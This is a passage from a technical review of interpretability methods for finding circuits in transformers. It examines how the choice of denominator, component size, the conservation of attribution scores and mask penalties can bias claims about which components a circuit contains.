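The first term covers the heads. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, each of which can read from the embedding and from every earlier head and MLP block. The second term covers the MLP block, which can also read from the heads in its own layer. With 12 heads, the formula simplifies to 481*i* + 49, so there are 49 candidates in the first layer and 5,340 in the twelfth. Adding the 157 edges that lead to the final output gives 32,491 for the whole model, which agrees with the count of about 32,000 for Conmy and colleagues'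 search.

Yu and colleagues plot the number of retained edges at each layer without dividing by the number of candidate edges. Their circuits for factual questions kept 2.09% of the edges. Keeping the same fraction at random would leave about one edge in the first layer and 112 in the last, and 77% of the edges entering any layer would enter one of the upper six. The reported concentration of edges in the upper layers could therefore arise without any preference for those layers.

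Their more detailed finding has the same weakness. They report that in the upper layers, edges from MLPs to attention heads outnumber edges from heads to MLPs. But the twelfth layer has 396 candidate edges from MLPs to heads, because 11 earlier MLPs can each feed 36 head inputs, and only 144 from heads to MLPs, because 144 heads can each feed one MLP. In the first layer, the counts are 0 and 12.

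An excess in the upper layers may still exist, but showing it would require retention rates for each layer. Results from speech models give some reason to expect the opposite. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery* reports that the trained masks in those models closed most query and key connections from early layers. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, the mask would drop many of the extra candidates in its upper layers. The paper also proposes restricting query, key and value inputs to the two most recent layers to save memory. In a model of GPT-2's size, that would cut the candidates for the twelfth layer from 5,340 to 1,092, so the base rate for depth depends on the search settings as well as the network.

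The finding about weights is better supported. Every layer of GPT-2 has the same number of attention weights, so a raw count and a retention rate show the same pattern. In two speech models, the fraction of weights kept also fell from earlier to later layers on every task.

Another of Yu and colleagues' findings still holds when edges are counted. When they pruned only edges on the IOI task, the circuit kept 19% of the nodes but every MLP block. The last MLP block has a single outgoing edge, which leads to the output, so a random mask that kept 3% of the edges, the same share as theirs, would leave that block connected only 3% of the time.

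### Weighted edges as a common measure of size

The sizes of two circuits are hard to compare when one is made of nodes and the other of weights or edges. Yu and colleagues' circuits for factual questions contain 3.25% of the model's weights and 2.09% of its edges but 80.8% of its nodes, because a node stays in the circuit even when most of its weights and edges have been removed. The same circuit could be described as very sparse or as most of the model, depending on which of these is counted.

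Mueller and colleagues needed one measure of size for their MIB benchmark, which compares methods that select edges, nodes or parts of nodes. They count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and they count part of a node as the same fraction of those edges. The weighted edge count of a circuit *C* is

|*C*| = Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ |*Nᵤ* ∩ *N*꜀| / |*Nᵤ*|,

where the sum runs over the edges in the circuit, *Nᵤ* is the set of neurons in the node *u* that an edge leaves, and *N*꜀ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of possible edges turns the count into a fraction of the model. "Neuron" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere. It refers to any coordinate of a hidden vector, so an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 768 of them at its output, not the 3,072 in its middle.

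Suppose a circuit includes the first MLP block of GPT-2 small. In the graph described above, this block has 408 outgoing edges, 37 to each of the 11 later layers and one to the output. If the circuit keeps all of these edges but only 192 of the block's 768 output coordinates, the block contributes 102 to the count.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the same count to compare eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. The count suits this purpose because it measures every method's circuits the same way, but it also influences the ranking. On the IOI task in Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues measured how far faithfulness departs from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. Selecting nodes with integrated gradients scored 0.19, while selecting edges with a similar method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues attribute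 the poor results for nodes to the way they are counted, since including one node adds all its edges to the circuit's size.

The weighted edge count depends heavily on a component's depth and hardly at all on how much computation the component contains, so it can't replace counting weights. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges and the MLP block beside it has 408, although the block has 24 times as many weights. The last MLP block has as many weights as the first but only one outgoing edge.

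### Splitting MLP blocks into neurons

A researcher can also split the MLP blocks into neurons, which brings the units closer in size but reverses the base rates. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 MLP neurons and 672 heads. If the heads stay whole, MLP units go from 4% of the candidates to 99.7%, and their enrichment ratio cannot exceed 1.003. Li and Subramani left heads out of their neuron search, so MLPs have a base rate of 100% and an enrichment ratio of exactly 1. Neither kind of search could confirm or refute the excess of MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found with larger units.

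Splitting the block also changes sparsity, and the change depends on how a researcher splits it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output. Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

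Neuron circuits needed about a hundredth as many units as output circuits, although the model has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but not on the output coordinates, which encourages the model to give individual neurons distinct roles. Consistent with this, they found that neuron scores were more spread out and had more outliers, so a few top-ranked neurons accounted for more of the total effect.

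The choice between neurons and outputs also changed where the circuit seemed to be. Arora and colleagues found that the top-ranked neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the top-ranked output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. Both come from the same MLP blocks, so a claim that a task depends on late MLPs could be true for output coordinates but not for neurons.

A circuit's share of all nodes also depends on what counts as a separate node. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different positions in the sentence as different nodes. One neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions in their list of the most important nodes for one sentence pattern. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 200 nodes include at most 0.04% of them. Over the six positions in such a sentence, there are 2.75 million candidate nodes, and 200 is 0.007% of those. In a longer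 sentence, a circuit of 200 nodes would look even sparser because there would be more candidates.

Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Because most features are inactive on any one prompt, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of only those features with a nonzero score. This selected between 1,070 and 3,110 of the 425,984 features, or less than 1%, so a "10%" feature circuit and a "10%" neuron circuit are different fractions of their pools.

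### Which denominator fits which claim

GPT-2 small shows how widely the base rate of a single component type can vary. All the figures in this table describe MLPs in the same network:

| What one counts | MLP units | All units | Base rate of MLPs | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | 12 | 156 | 7.7% | 13 |
| MLP blocks, with each head split into four nodes | 12 | 588 | 2.0% | 49 |
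| Edges, by the component they leave | 2,454 | 32,491 | 7.6% | 13 |
| Edges, by the component they enter | 1,014 | 32,491 | 3.1% | 32 |
| Whole heads and single MLP neurons | 36,864 | 37,008 | 99.6% | 1.004 |
| Weights | 56.7 million | 85.1 million | 66.6% | 1.5 |

If the claim is that a method selects MLP blocks more often than heads, the right denominator is the set of nodes it could select. Li and Subramani's tenfold enrichment is correct in this sense, but it describes the method's selections, and a method might select blocks mainly because they are large.

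A claim that a circuit is a small part of the network should be based on a count of weights, because a tenth of the nodes can contain three quarters of the weights. The weighted edge count is better for ranking methods that select different kinds of unit, provided that all the methods use the same graph.

Claims about depth need a separate denominator for each layer. For edges, the denominator is the number of candidate edges that enter the layer, or the number that leave it if the claim is about where information comes from. For weights, raw counts are enough if every layer has the same number of weights.

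The hardest claim to support is that a task uses more of the MLPs' capacity than of the attention heads'. It requires a count of weights or neurons, and a method that selected them one at a time. A method that keeps a whole MLP block doesn't show which of the block's 75.5 million weights the task needs. The Addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains 77% of the model's weights, but the task may depend on only a small fraction of them.

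## How component size affects attribution scores

An enrichment ratio with the right denominator shows that a method favours a component type, but the reason may be the size of those components. Methods that score single weights tend to give higher scores to weights in small layers, while methods that score whole components tend to give higher scores to large components.

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved the first effect for some networks in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. They were studying pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller, and wanted to explain why some methods remove every weight in one layer, which makes the network untrainable, while other layers still have weights that could be removed.

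### The conservation law

The theorem covers scores of the form

score(*θ*) = *θ* × ∂*R*/∂*θ*,

where *θ* is a weight and *R* is any single number computed from the network's output, such as the loss. Setting *θ* to zero changes *R* by approximately minus this score.

Take a hidden neuron *j*. It receives *zⱼ* = Σₖ *θⱼₖaₖ*, where the *aₖ* are the activations of the previous layer, and it outputs *aⱼ* = *φ*(*zⱼ*). The gradient for an incoming weight is ∂*R*/∂*θⱼₖ* = *aₖ* ∂*R*/∂*zⱼ*, so the scores of all the incoming weights add up to

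Σₖ *θⱼₖaₖ* ∂*R*/∂*zⱼ* = *zⱼ* ∂*R*/∂*zⱼ*.

Each outgoing weight *θᵢⱼ* multiplies *aⱼ*, so the scores of the outgoing weights add up to

Σᵢ *θᵢⱼaⱼ* ∂*R*/∂*zᵢ* = *aⱼ* ∂*R*/∂*aⱼ*.

By the chain rule, ∂*R*/∂*zⱼ* = *φ*′(*zⱼ*) ∂*R*/∂*aⱼ*. The two totals are therefore equal if *φ*(*z*) = *φ*′(*z*)*z*. Functions with this property are called homogeneous. One example is ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

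In a plain network, where each layer feeds only the next, adding up these totals over all the neurons in a layer shows that the weight matrix before the layer has the same total score as the one after it. Repeating the step gives every matrix in the network the same total, *C* = Σ *y* ∂*R*/∂*y*, where the sum runs over the outputs *y*. A layer with *N* weights therefore has an average score of *C*/*N*. (With biases, the constant is a layer's weight total plus the total for all biases from that layer onwards.)

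More generally, the total is *C* for any set of weights that every path from input to output crosses, as long as the set has no unnecessary members. The law holds for both random and trained weights, and for any *R*. A difference in average score between two layers of different sizes is therefore not evidence about the task.

### Two layers under one cut-off

Suppose one layer has 10 weights and another has 1,000, and each has a total score of 1. Suppose also that the scores in each layer are spread evenly between zero and twice the layer's average. A researcher ranks all 1,010 weights together and keeps the top 101, which puts the cut-off at about 0.0018:

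| Layer | Average score | Highest score | Weights kept | Retention rate | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10 weights) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Large (1,000 weights) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 91.1 | 9% | 0.9 |

The small layer's enrichment ratio is almost at its maximum of 10, although the two layers contribute equally to the total. If a stricter cut-off kept only ten weights, nearly all of them would come from the small layer.

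The high scores in the small layer are accurate, because each of its weights does carry more of the output, and removing a few of them can do a lot of damage. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. Its first layer has only 192 of the 29,120 weights that the method could remove. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer left 38 in the first layer and cut off 46% of its filters from the input. The network's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over types of traffic, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas left the first layer intact, macro-F1 fell by only about 0.01. Individual weights in small layers can therefore matter a great deal, but they would for almost any task.

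### Measurements on VGG-19

Tanaka and colleagues tested the law on VGG-19, an image-recognition network, using ImageNet images and random starting weights. They plotted each layer's average score against 1/*N* and found the predicted inverse relation. The relation also held for SNIP and GraSP, two pruning scores that the theorem does not strictly cover. SNIP uses the absolute value of weight times gradient, and GraSP replaces the gradient with a quantity that also depends on the curvature of the loss.

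They then pruned the network to as little as a millionth of its original size. SNIP and GraSP removed weights most aggressively from the largest layers. Random pruning took the same fraction from every layer, so the smallest layer was the first to lose all its weights. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, emptied the widest layers first because standard initialization gives wider layers smaller weights. The network was untrained, so none of these patterns can reflect what its layers do.

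Tanaka and colleagues propose recalculating the scores after each round of pruning. When a large layer loses weights, its total score must still match the other layers' totals, so the average score of its remaining weights rises. If the large layer in the example shrank to 100 weights and the totals stayed at 1, its average would rise from 0.001 to 0.01. Repeated scoring helped SNIP but did not fully prevent it from emptying layers. Their own method avoids this by combining 100 rounds of scoring with scores that are always positive. Attribution methods for circuits usually score every unit once and then apply a cut-off, so they lack this correction.

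### Where the law fails in transformers

Transformers do not meet the theorem's conditions. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is not homogeneous, and neither is SiLU, which Llama and Qwen models use.

Residual connections cause a larger problem because they let information bypass any attention or MLP block. The weights in one block therefore do not separate the input from the output, so the theorem does not require different blocks to have equal totals.

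A weaker version of this result holds inside a block. Multiplying all of an attention block's value weights by 1.01 changes the block's output exactly as much as doing the same to its output projection weights. Leaving biases aside, the two matrices must therefore have the same total signed score. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight query heads share each value projection, so the value matrix has an eighth as many weights as the output projection and an average signed score eight times as large on every task. The same argument applies to a LayerNorm and the matrix that follows it, which is consistent with LayerNorm's enrichment in GPT-2, although that result came from a learned mask. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) reports a parallel result about quantities that stay constant during an idealised form of training. A residual block conserves the same quantities as it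 would without its bypass.

Normalisation changes the conserved total. If a network applies BatchNorm directly after a layer, rescaling a neuron's incoming weights does not affect the output, so their scores must add up to zero. Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless found the inverse relation for SNIP and GraSP in a version of VGG-19 with BatchNorm. In a transformer like GPT-2, multiplying everything written to the residual stream by the same factor would also leave the output practically unchanged, because each LayerNorm removes the factor. The scores of all the weights that write to the stream, including the embeddings, therefore add up to something close to zero.

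Finally, the law applies to sums of signed scores, while most rankings use absolute values. A layer with scores of 5 and −4 has the same total as one with scores of 1 and 0, but its average absolute score is nine times as large. If the signs were random, a layer's total would typically grow with √*N*, so layers could have equal totals even if their absolute scores fell only as 1/√*N*. The average absolute scores of the layers in the example above would then differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The SNIP results suggest that the steeper 1/*N* fall can occur in practice, but Tanaka and colleagues did not test transformers.

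### Why large components score higher as nodes

Attribution methods typically score a whole head or MLP block by multiplying the change in each coordinate of its output by the gradient for that coordinate and summing the products. An MLP block ends with a matrix multiplication, so its score equals the sum of its neurons' scores if the method computes all of them from the same gradients. A head's score is likewise a sum over its value channels, the coordinates of the vector it passes to the output projection.

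In Llama-3.2-3B, an MLP block sums over 8,192 neurons and an attention head sums over 128 channels, a ratio of 64. If individual neurons and channels had scores of similar size, the block's score would be about 64 times the head's when all the signs agreed, and about 8 times when the signs were random. Even if attention and MLP had equal total scores in a layer, the attention total would be divided among 24 heads, while the MLP total would belong to a single block. These effects could produce much of the tenfold node enrichment that Li and Subramani found for MLP blocks.

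The effect also favours attention when heads are the larger units. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares circuits that treat each attention head as one unit with circuits that treat each of a head's 64 channels as a unit. Counting whole heads raised attention's apparent share by two thirds and cut the measured circuit size by more than half.

Some attribution methods give the same total score at every layer. Arora and colleagues proved this for RelP, provided that the method halves the gradients that pass through the multiplication in a gated MLP block. But each layer's total includes the score of whatever bypasses the block in the residual stream, so individual blocks can still have very different scores.

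Which components a method selects depends on the distribution of scores as well as their average. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block's 14,336 neurons have the same total RelP score as its 4,096 output coordinates, so the average neuron's score is 3.5 times lower than the average coordinate's. Yet Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits were far smaller than their output-coordinate circuits, because a few neurons had very high scores.

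Recent work still ranks components of different sizes together. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, ranks heads and MLP blocks in one list by absolute score and adds them to the circuit from the top until it reaches 85% faithfulness. An MLP block's rank depends on the attribution method as well as the block's size. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that MLPs drive the disagreement between methods' rankings on the MIB benchmark. Dividing each component's score by its number of units would remove the advantage of large blocks but could introduce a bias towards small ones.

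### Scoring the entries of a LoRA adapter

Sehanobish and Lovering's finding about value projections involves a third kind of score, which uses the gradient alone. They studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes each pretrained matrix *W*₀ and learns a small addition to it:

*y* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*.

Here *A* maps the input to a few numbers (8 or 32 in the experiments), and *B* maps those numbers to the output. Sehanobish and Lovering froze *A* at random values, started *B* at zero and asked which entries of *B* to train if only a few thousand could change. They call the selected entries a circuit, although these entries are places where training would help, not parts of the original network.

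They ran the model on 50 examples and gave each entry one of two scores, where *gₖ* is the entry's gradient on example *k* and *n* is the number of examples:

- *Ŝ* = |(1/*n*) Σₖ *gₖ*|, which is high if the gradient is large and usually has the same sign.
- *F̂* = (1/*n*) Σₖ *gₖ*², which is high if the gradient is large, whatever its sign.

They then selected the top entries across all layers. The conservation law does not constrain these scores, because every entry of *B* is zero at the start, which makes weight times gradient zero everywhere.

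Size could still matter in other ways. The gradient for an entry of *B* is the gradient at one coordinate of the matrix's output times one coordinate of *Ax*, summed over positions in the text. The starting values of *A* have variance 2/*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs, and this scaling cancels the direct effect of having more inputs. Query, key and value projections all read the same vector, so differences between their scores come almost entirely from the gradients at their outputs.

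### What the scores selected

The next table gives the composition of the top 10,000 entries by *Ŝ* in Qwen2.5-3B, using examples from MATH, a set of competition problems. Gate and Up are the two matrices that feed the neurons of a gated MLP block, and Down maps the neurons back to the residual stream.

| Projection | Share of adapter entries | Share of pretrained weights | Share of top 10,000 | Enrichment by adapter entries | Enrichment by pretrained weights |
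|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 7.1% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Key | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Value | 0.9% | 0.7% | 23.6% | 26 | 35 |
| Output | 7.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Gate | 38.4% | 29.3% | 17.3% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Up | 38.4% | 29.3% | 19.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Down | 7.1% | 29.3% | 19.1% | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Value projections are heavily enriched with either denominator. In the 3B and 7B models, on MATH and on the school-level problems of GSM8K, they made up 21–39% of the top 10,000 despite having only about 1% of the adapter entries. Gate and Up together have 77% of the entries but made up only 16–44% of the top 10,000.

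Whether Down is enriched or depleted depends on the denominator. It is enriched 2.7-fold relative to the entries that the method could select, but depleted relative to the pretrained weights, about as much as Gate and Up. The two results differ because *B* has one row for each output of the matrix, and Down has 2,048 outputs but 11,008 inputs, so it has few adapter entries for a matrix of its size. The table therefore does not support a claim that fine-tuning depends especially on the model's Down weights.

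Sehanobish and Lovering explain the pattern by proximity to the residual stream. They say that value and key projections read from the stream, output and Down projections write to it, and Gate, Up and query projections do neither directly. But Gate, Up and query projections read the normalised stream in the same way as value projections, so proximity cannot explain why they score lower.

The difference seems to come from gradient size. Gate and Up gradients kept the same sign across examples about as consistently as value gradients did. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average gradient was 0.042 for value projections, 0.013 for Up and 0.010 for Gate. Width might contribute to this gap. Wide layers usually start training with smaller weights, so Down could pass a smaller gradient back to Gate and Up through each of its many inputs.

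Only the concentration in value projections is consistent across model families and scales, although Sehanobish and Lovering also describe the concentration in output and Down projections as stable. In the Qwen models, output projections ranged from 2% to 60% of the selection, and Down projections from 0.1% to 19%. In Llama-3.2-3B, with examples from the instruction-following dataset Alpaca, Down projections made up 91.5% of the selection and value projections 6.6%.

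### Training the selected entries

Sehanobish and Lovering compared training the selected entries with training an equal number of random ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it produces several answers to each question and receives rewards for the correct ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the results:

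| Training | Model and test | Before training | Random entries | *Ŝ* entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-3B, seven benchmarks | 65.6 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 13.2 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
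| GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

They conclude that the choice of entries matters little in supervised fine-tuning and a great deal in reinforcement learning. On the seven-benchmark average, random entries came within a point of the *Ŝ* entries in all five models in the main comparison. But the GSM8K result for the 1.5B model, reported only in an appendix, is a large exception. With GRPO, random entries achieved almost nothing in the Qwen base models but nearly matched full LoRA on MATH-500 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

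The 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K before training is also uncertain. The main results list it as 9.5%, but another table lists it as 44.5%. If the second figure is right, training random entries with GRPO sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the contrast to how gradients accumulate. In the 1.5B model on GSM8K, supervised gradients at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, so almost any entry received consistent updates. With GRPO the similarity was 0.08, and most updates cancelled out. This may not be the whole explanation, because the GRPO similarity was 0.41 in the 7B model, yet random entries still gained only 0.3 points on GSM8K.

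They also ran a knockout test on adapters they had trained in full. They set a fraction of the entries of *B* to zero, either in order of *F̂* or at random, and measured accuracy at nine fractions from 0.1% to 75%. Removing high-scoring entries lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all four combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap between the two methods was 12.2 points, for the 7B model on MATH, where the whole adapter had added 21.6 points. For the same model on GSM8K, the largest gap was 2.5 points, and the whole adapter had added 5.7. Both gaps are maximums over the nine fractions, and the random removals used a single seed, so these figures probably overstate the typical difference.

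Both tests drew their random entries uniformly from the whole adapter rather than matching them to the selection by projection type and layer. About 77% of the random entries were therefore in Gate and Up, and they were spread across all layers. The *Ŝ* and *F̂* selections for the Qwen base models contained far more value entries and mostly came from the first five layers. The advantage of the selected entries could therefore come from their projection type, their depth or the individual entries.

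When Sehanobish and Lovering used *F̂* to select whole rows of *B*, with a similar total number of entries, GRPO brought the 1.5B model to 41.6% on GSM8K, compared with 63.2% when they selected entries individually. The choice of individual entries may therefore matter, but Sehanobish and Lovering do not report which projections and layers the rows came from.

### Do shared value weights collect larger gradients?

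Grouped query attention could explain part of the excess of value projections. When several query heads share a value projection, the gradient at each of its outputs is the sum of the gradients from all those heads. With eight heads, the sum would be eight times as large as a single head's gradient if the gradients were identical, and about 2.8 times as large if they were unrelated. Sharing also reduces the number of value weights, so the smallest projections would have the largest gradients. Sehanobish and Lovering did not test this hypothesis.

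Their results for the Alpaca data allow a rough check across models. *GQA-μP* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, which uses grouped query attention, has four query heads per value head. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) lists 28 query heads and four value heads for the vision version of Qwen2.5-7B, or seven query heads per value head.

| Model | Query heads per value head | Value share of adapter entries | Value share of top 10,000 | Enrichment ratio |
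|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 3.7% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2.4% | 51.3% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1.0% | 53.9% | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 0.9% | 35.3% | 40 |

Enrichment is higher in the models with more sharing, as the hypothesis predicts. But more sharing also lowers the base rate, so enrichment would rise even if value components made up the same share of the selection. The two models with the most sharing are also both from the Qwen family.

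The same groups of heads also share key projections, which provides another check. In Qwen2.5-3B, key entries were about 17 times as likely as query entries to reach the top 10,000 on MATH, which fits the hypothesis. But in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average key gradient was 0.007, barely above the 0.006 for queries and a sixth of the 0.042 for values. Sharing alone therefore cannot explain why value projections stand out. A change to a value directly changes the attention block's output, while a change to a key acts only by shifting the attention weights, and this difference may matter more. Training otherwise identical models with different group sizes would separate the two effects.

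## How penalties and starting values shape learned masks

The mask prior is a masking method's tendency to keep or drop a unit before any evidence from the task is considered. It biases learned masks but not attribution scores, and it depends on the penalty for open gates, the gates' starting values and how units share gates. If the mask prior differs between component types, a circuit can contain too many components of one type for reasons unrelated to the task.

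### How mask training works

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, describe a procedure that Yu and colleagues' DiscoGP follows closely:

1. Every unit receives a logit *l*, a number that training can change. The sigmoid function σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˡ) converts it into a probability of keeping the unit.
2. At each training step, the method adds random noise to the logit, divides by a temperature and applies the sigmoid. The result is a soft gate *s* between 0 and 1, which exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(*l*).
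3. The method rounds *s* to 0 or 1 and multiplies the unit by the result. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of *s* instead. This is the straight-through step.
4. Gradient descent changes the logits to reduce a task loss plus a sparsity penalty on open gates. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Training stops after a set number of steps or at a chosen sparsity. The circuit consists of the units whose keep probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5.

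Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced the hard-concrete gate as an alternative to rounding in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*. It stretches the soft gate to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it to between 0 and 1, so some gates are exactly 0 or 1 while the others still have a gradient. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied these gates to BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, and *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reuses their method.

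Multiplying a weight *w* by a gate *b* gives an effective weight of *bw*, so the gradient for the gate is *w* times the gradient for the effective weight. Many attribution methods use this same product as a score. Component size can therefore influence masks as well as those scores.

### The penalty as a prior probability

Suppose that, before seeing any data, a researcher believes each of *n* units belongs in the circuit with probability π, independently of the others. A mask with *k* open gates then has log prior probability

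*k* log π + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − π) = *n* log(1 − π) − *k* log((1 − π)/π).

The first term on the right is the same for every mask. Finding the most probable mask given the data therefore means minimising

−log-likelihood + λ*k*, where λ = log((1 − π)/π).

A penalty of λ per open gate thus acts like a prior inclusion probability of π. For π = 5%, λ is log 19, or about 2.9 nats (units of natural logarithm), so a unit is worth keeping only if it makes the data more than 19 times as likely. For any π below 50%, the most probable mask drops every unit that contributes nothing, so a π of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of irrelevant units will stay.

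Louizos and colleagues train the weights together with the gates, so they interpret λ as the amount of information needed to encode the value of a weight whose gate is open, and treat the prior on the gates as a separate term. With frozen weights there are no new values to encode, so interpreting λ in terms of the prior on the gates fits better.

The equivalence requires a task loss that sums the negative log-likelihood over all the data. Many methods instead average the task loss over *N* examples and the penalty over *n* gates. If λₛ is the coefficient on the averaged penalty, the equivalent penalty per gate is *N*λₛ/*n*. In GPT-2 small, with 85 million gates, 1,000 examples and λₛ = 1, the penalty for keeping a weight would be about 0.00001 nats, which corresponds to a prior of almost exactly 50%. A prior of 5% would require a λₛ of about 250,000.

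Csordás and colleagues penalize the sum of the logits rather than the number of open gates, so their penalty has no such interpretation. It pushes every logit down equally, whatever its value.

### Charging a shared gate for its weights

When one gate controls a whole component, the researcher has to decide what an open gate should cost. Louizos and colleagues charge for every weight behind it:

penalty = λ Σ (number of weights in group *g*) × (probability that gate *g* is open).

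Without the size factor, the penalty is the same for every gate, as in *S^3martCirc* (2026), a method that trains masks over nodes.

The choice matters greatly when components differ in size. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 24 times as many weights as an attention head. If a head costs 0.1 nats, the two penalties imply these priors:

| Unit | Cost, flat charge | Prior probability | Cost, charge by weight | Prior probability |
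|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.1 | 47.5% |
| MLP block | 0.1 | 47.5% | 2.4 | 8.3% |

The gap widens quickly as the penalty grows. If a head's prior probability is 5%, a penalty proportional to the number of weights gives the MLP block odds of about 1 to 5 × 10³⁰. Neither penalty is neutral, because the flat penalty counts each weight in an MLP block 1/24 as much as a weight in a head, while the proportional penalty requires the block to contribute 24 times as much to the task as a head does.

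Louizos and colleagues' results show how strongly the size factor can affect composition. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with one gate for each input to each layer. In one run, the penalty was 0.1 nats per weight. In another, they set the penalty separately for each layer to offset the differences in size.

| Gates | Weights per gate | Cost per gate in first run | Retention rate, one penalty | Retention rate, separate penalties |
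|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 input pixels | 300 | 30 nats | 28% | 34% |
| 300 neurons, first hidden layer | 100 | 10 nats | 71% | 29% |
| 100 neurons, second hidden layer | 10 | 1 nat | 100% | 33% |

The second hidden layer has an enrichment ratio of 2.2 with one penalty and 1.0 with separate penalties. Both networks worked well, with error rates of 1.4% and 1.8%. In a convolutional network, switching to separate penalties reduced the last group of neurons from 462 of 500 to 25. Training the weights alongside the gates probably made it easier for the networks to adapt to either composition, so the effect could be smaller in a frozen network.

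The penalty alone doesn't determine a circuit's composition. Yu and colleagues also trained masks in which all the weights in an attention head or MLP block shared one gate. Their averaged penalty would penalize such a gate in proportion to its number of weights. Their node and weight densities imply that the circuits for grammatical agreement kept roughly 10 of the 12 MLP blocks and just over a third of the heads, while those for IOI and factual questions kept about 8 MLP blocks and 85% of the heads. Under the same penalty, MLP blocks were therefore overrepresented relative to heads on one task and underrepresented on the others.

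### The price of an edge in DiscoGP

DiscoGP trains gates on weights and edges with the sparsity loss

(1/number of weights) Σ σ(*l*) over weights + (1/number of edges) Σ σ(*l*) over edges.

The penalty averages over weights and edges separately, so closing 1% of the edges lowers it as much as closing 1% of the weights. GPT-2 small has 85,056,000 maskable weights and 32,491 edges, so closing one edge lowers the penalty about 2,600 times as much as closing one weight. Yu and colleagues' joint circuits kept 1.8–3.3% of the weights and 2.0–3.0% of the edges. These densities may be similar partly because the penalty treats the two sets equally, so the similarity is weak evidence about how the network distributes its computation.

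Within the first average, the loss penalizes keeping a LayerNorm scale as much as keeping an MLP weight, so parameters with high leverage carry a small penalty relative to their effect. DiscoGP's completeness loss could strengthen this bias. It favors circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing at chance, and moving a few LayerNorm scales into the circuit could disable the rest while adding little to the penalty. But the completeness loss can't explain LayerNorm's enrichment in GPT-2, because Ge and colleagues used only the faithfulness and sparseness losses.

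*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) sets separate sparsity targets for edges and nodes, which makes the trade-off between them explicit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* involves a similar choice, since the relative penalties on blocks, heads and neurons affect whether a circuit looks like a few whole components or many scattered neurons.

### Where the gates start

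Most methods start with nearly all gates open. Csordás and colleagues give every unit a keep probability of 0.9, or a logit of 2.2. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), which uses masks to find subnetworks that do not rely on misleading cues, starts from the same value. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses a starting bias of 5, or a probability of about 0.99, and describes a high starting probability as fundamental for good convergence.

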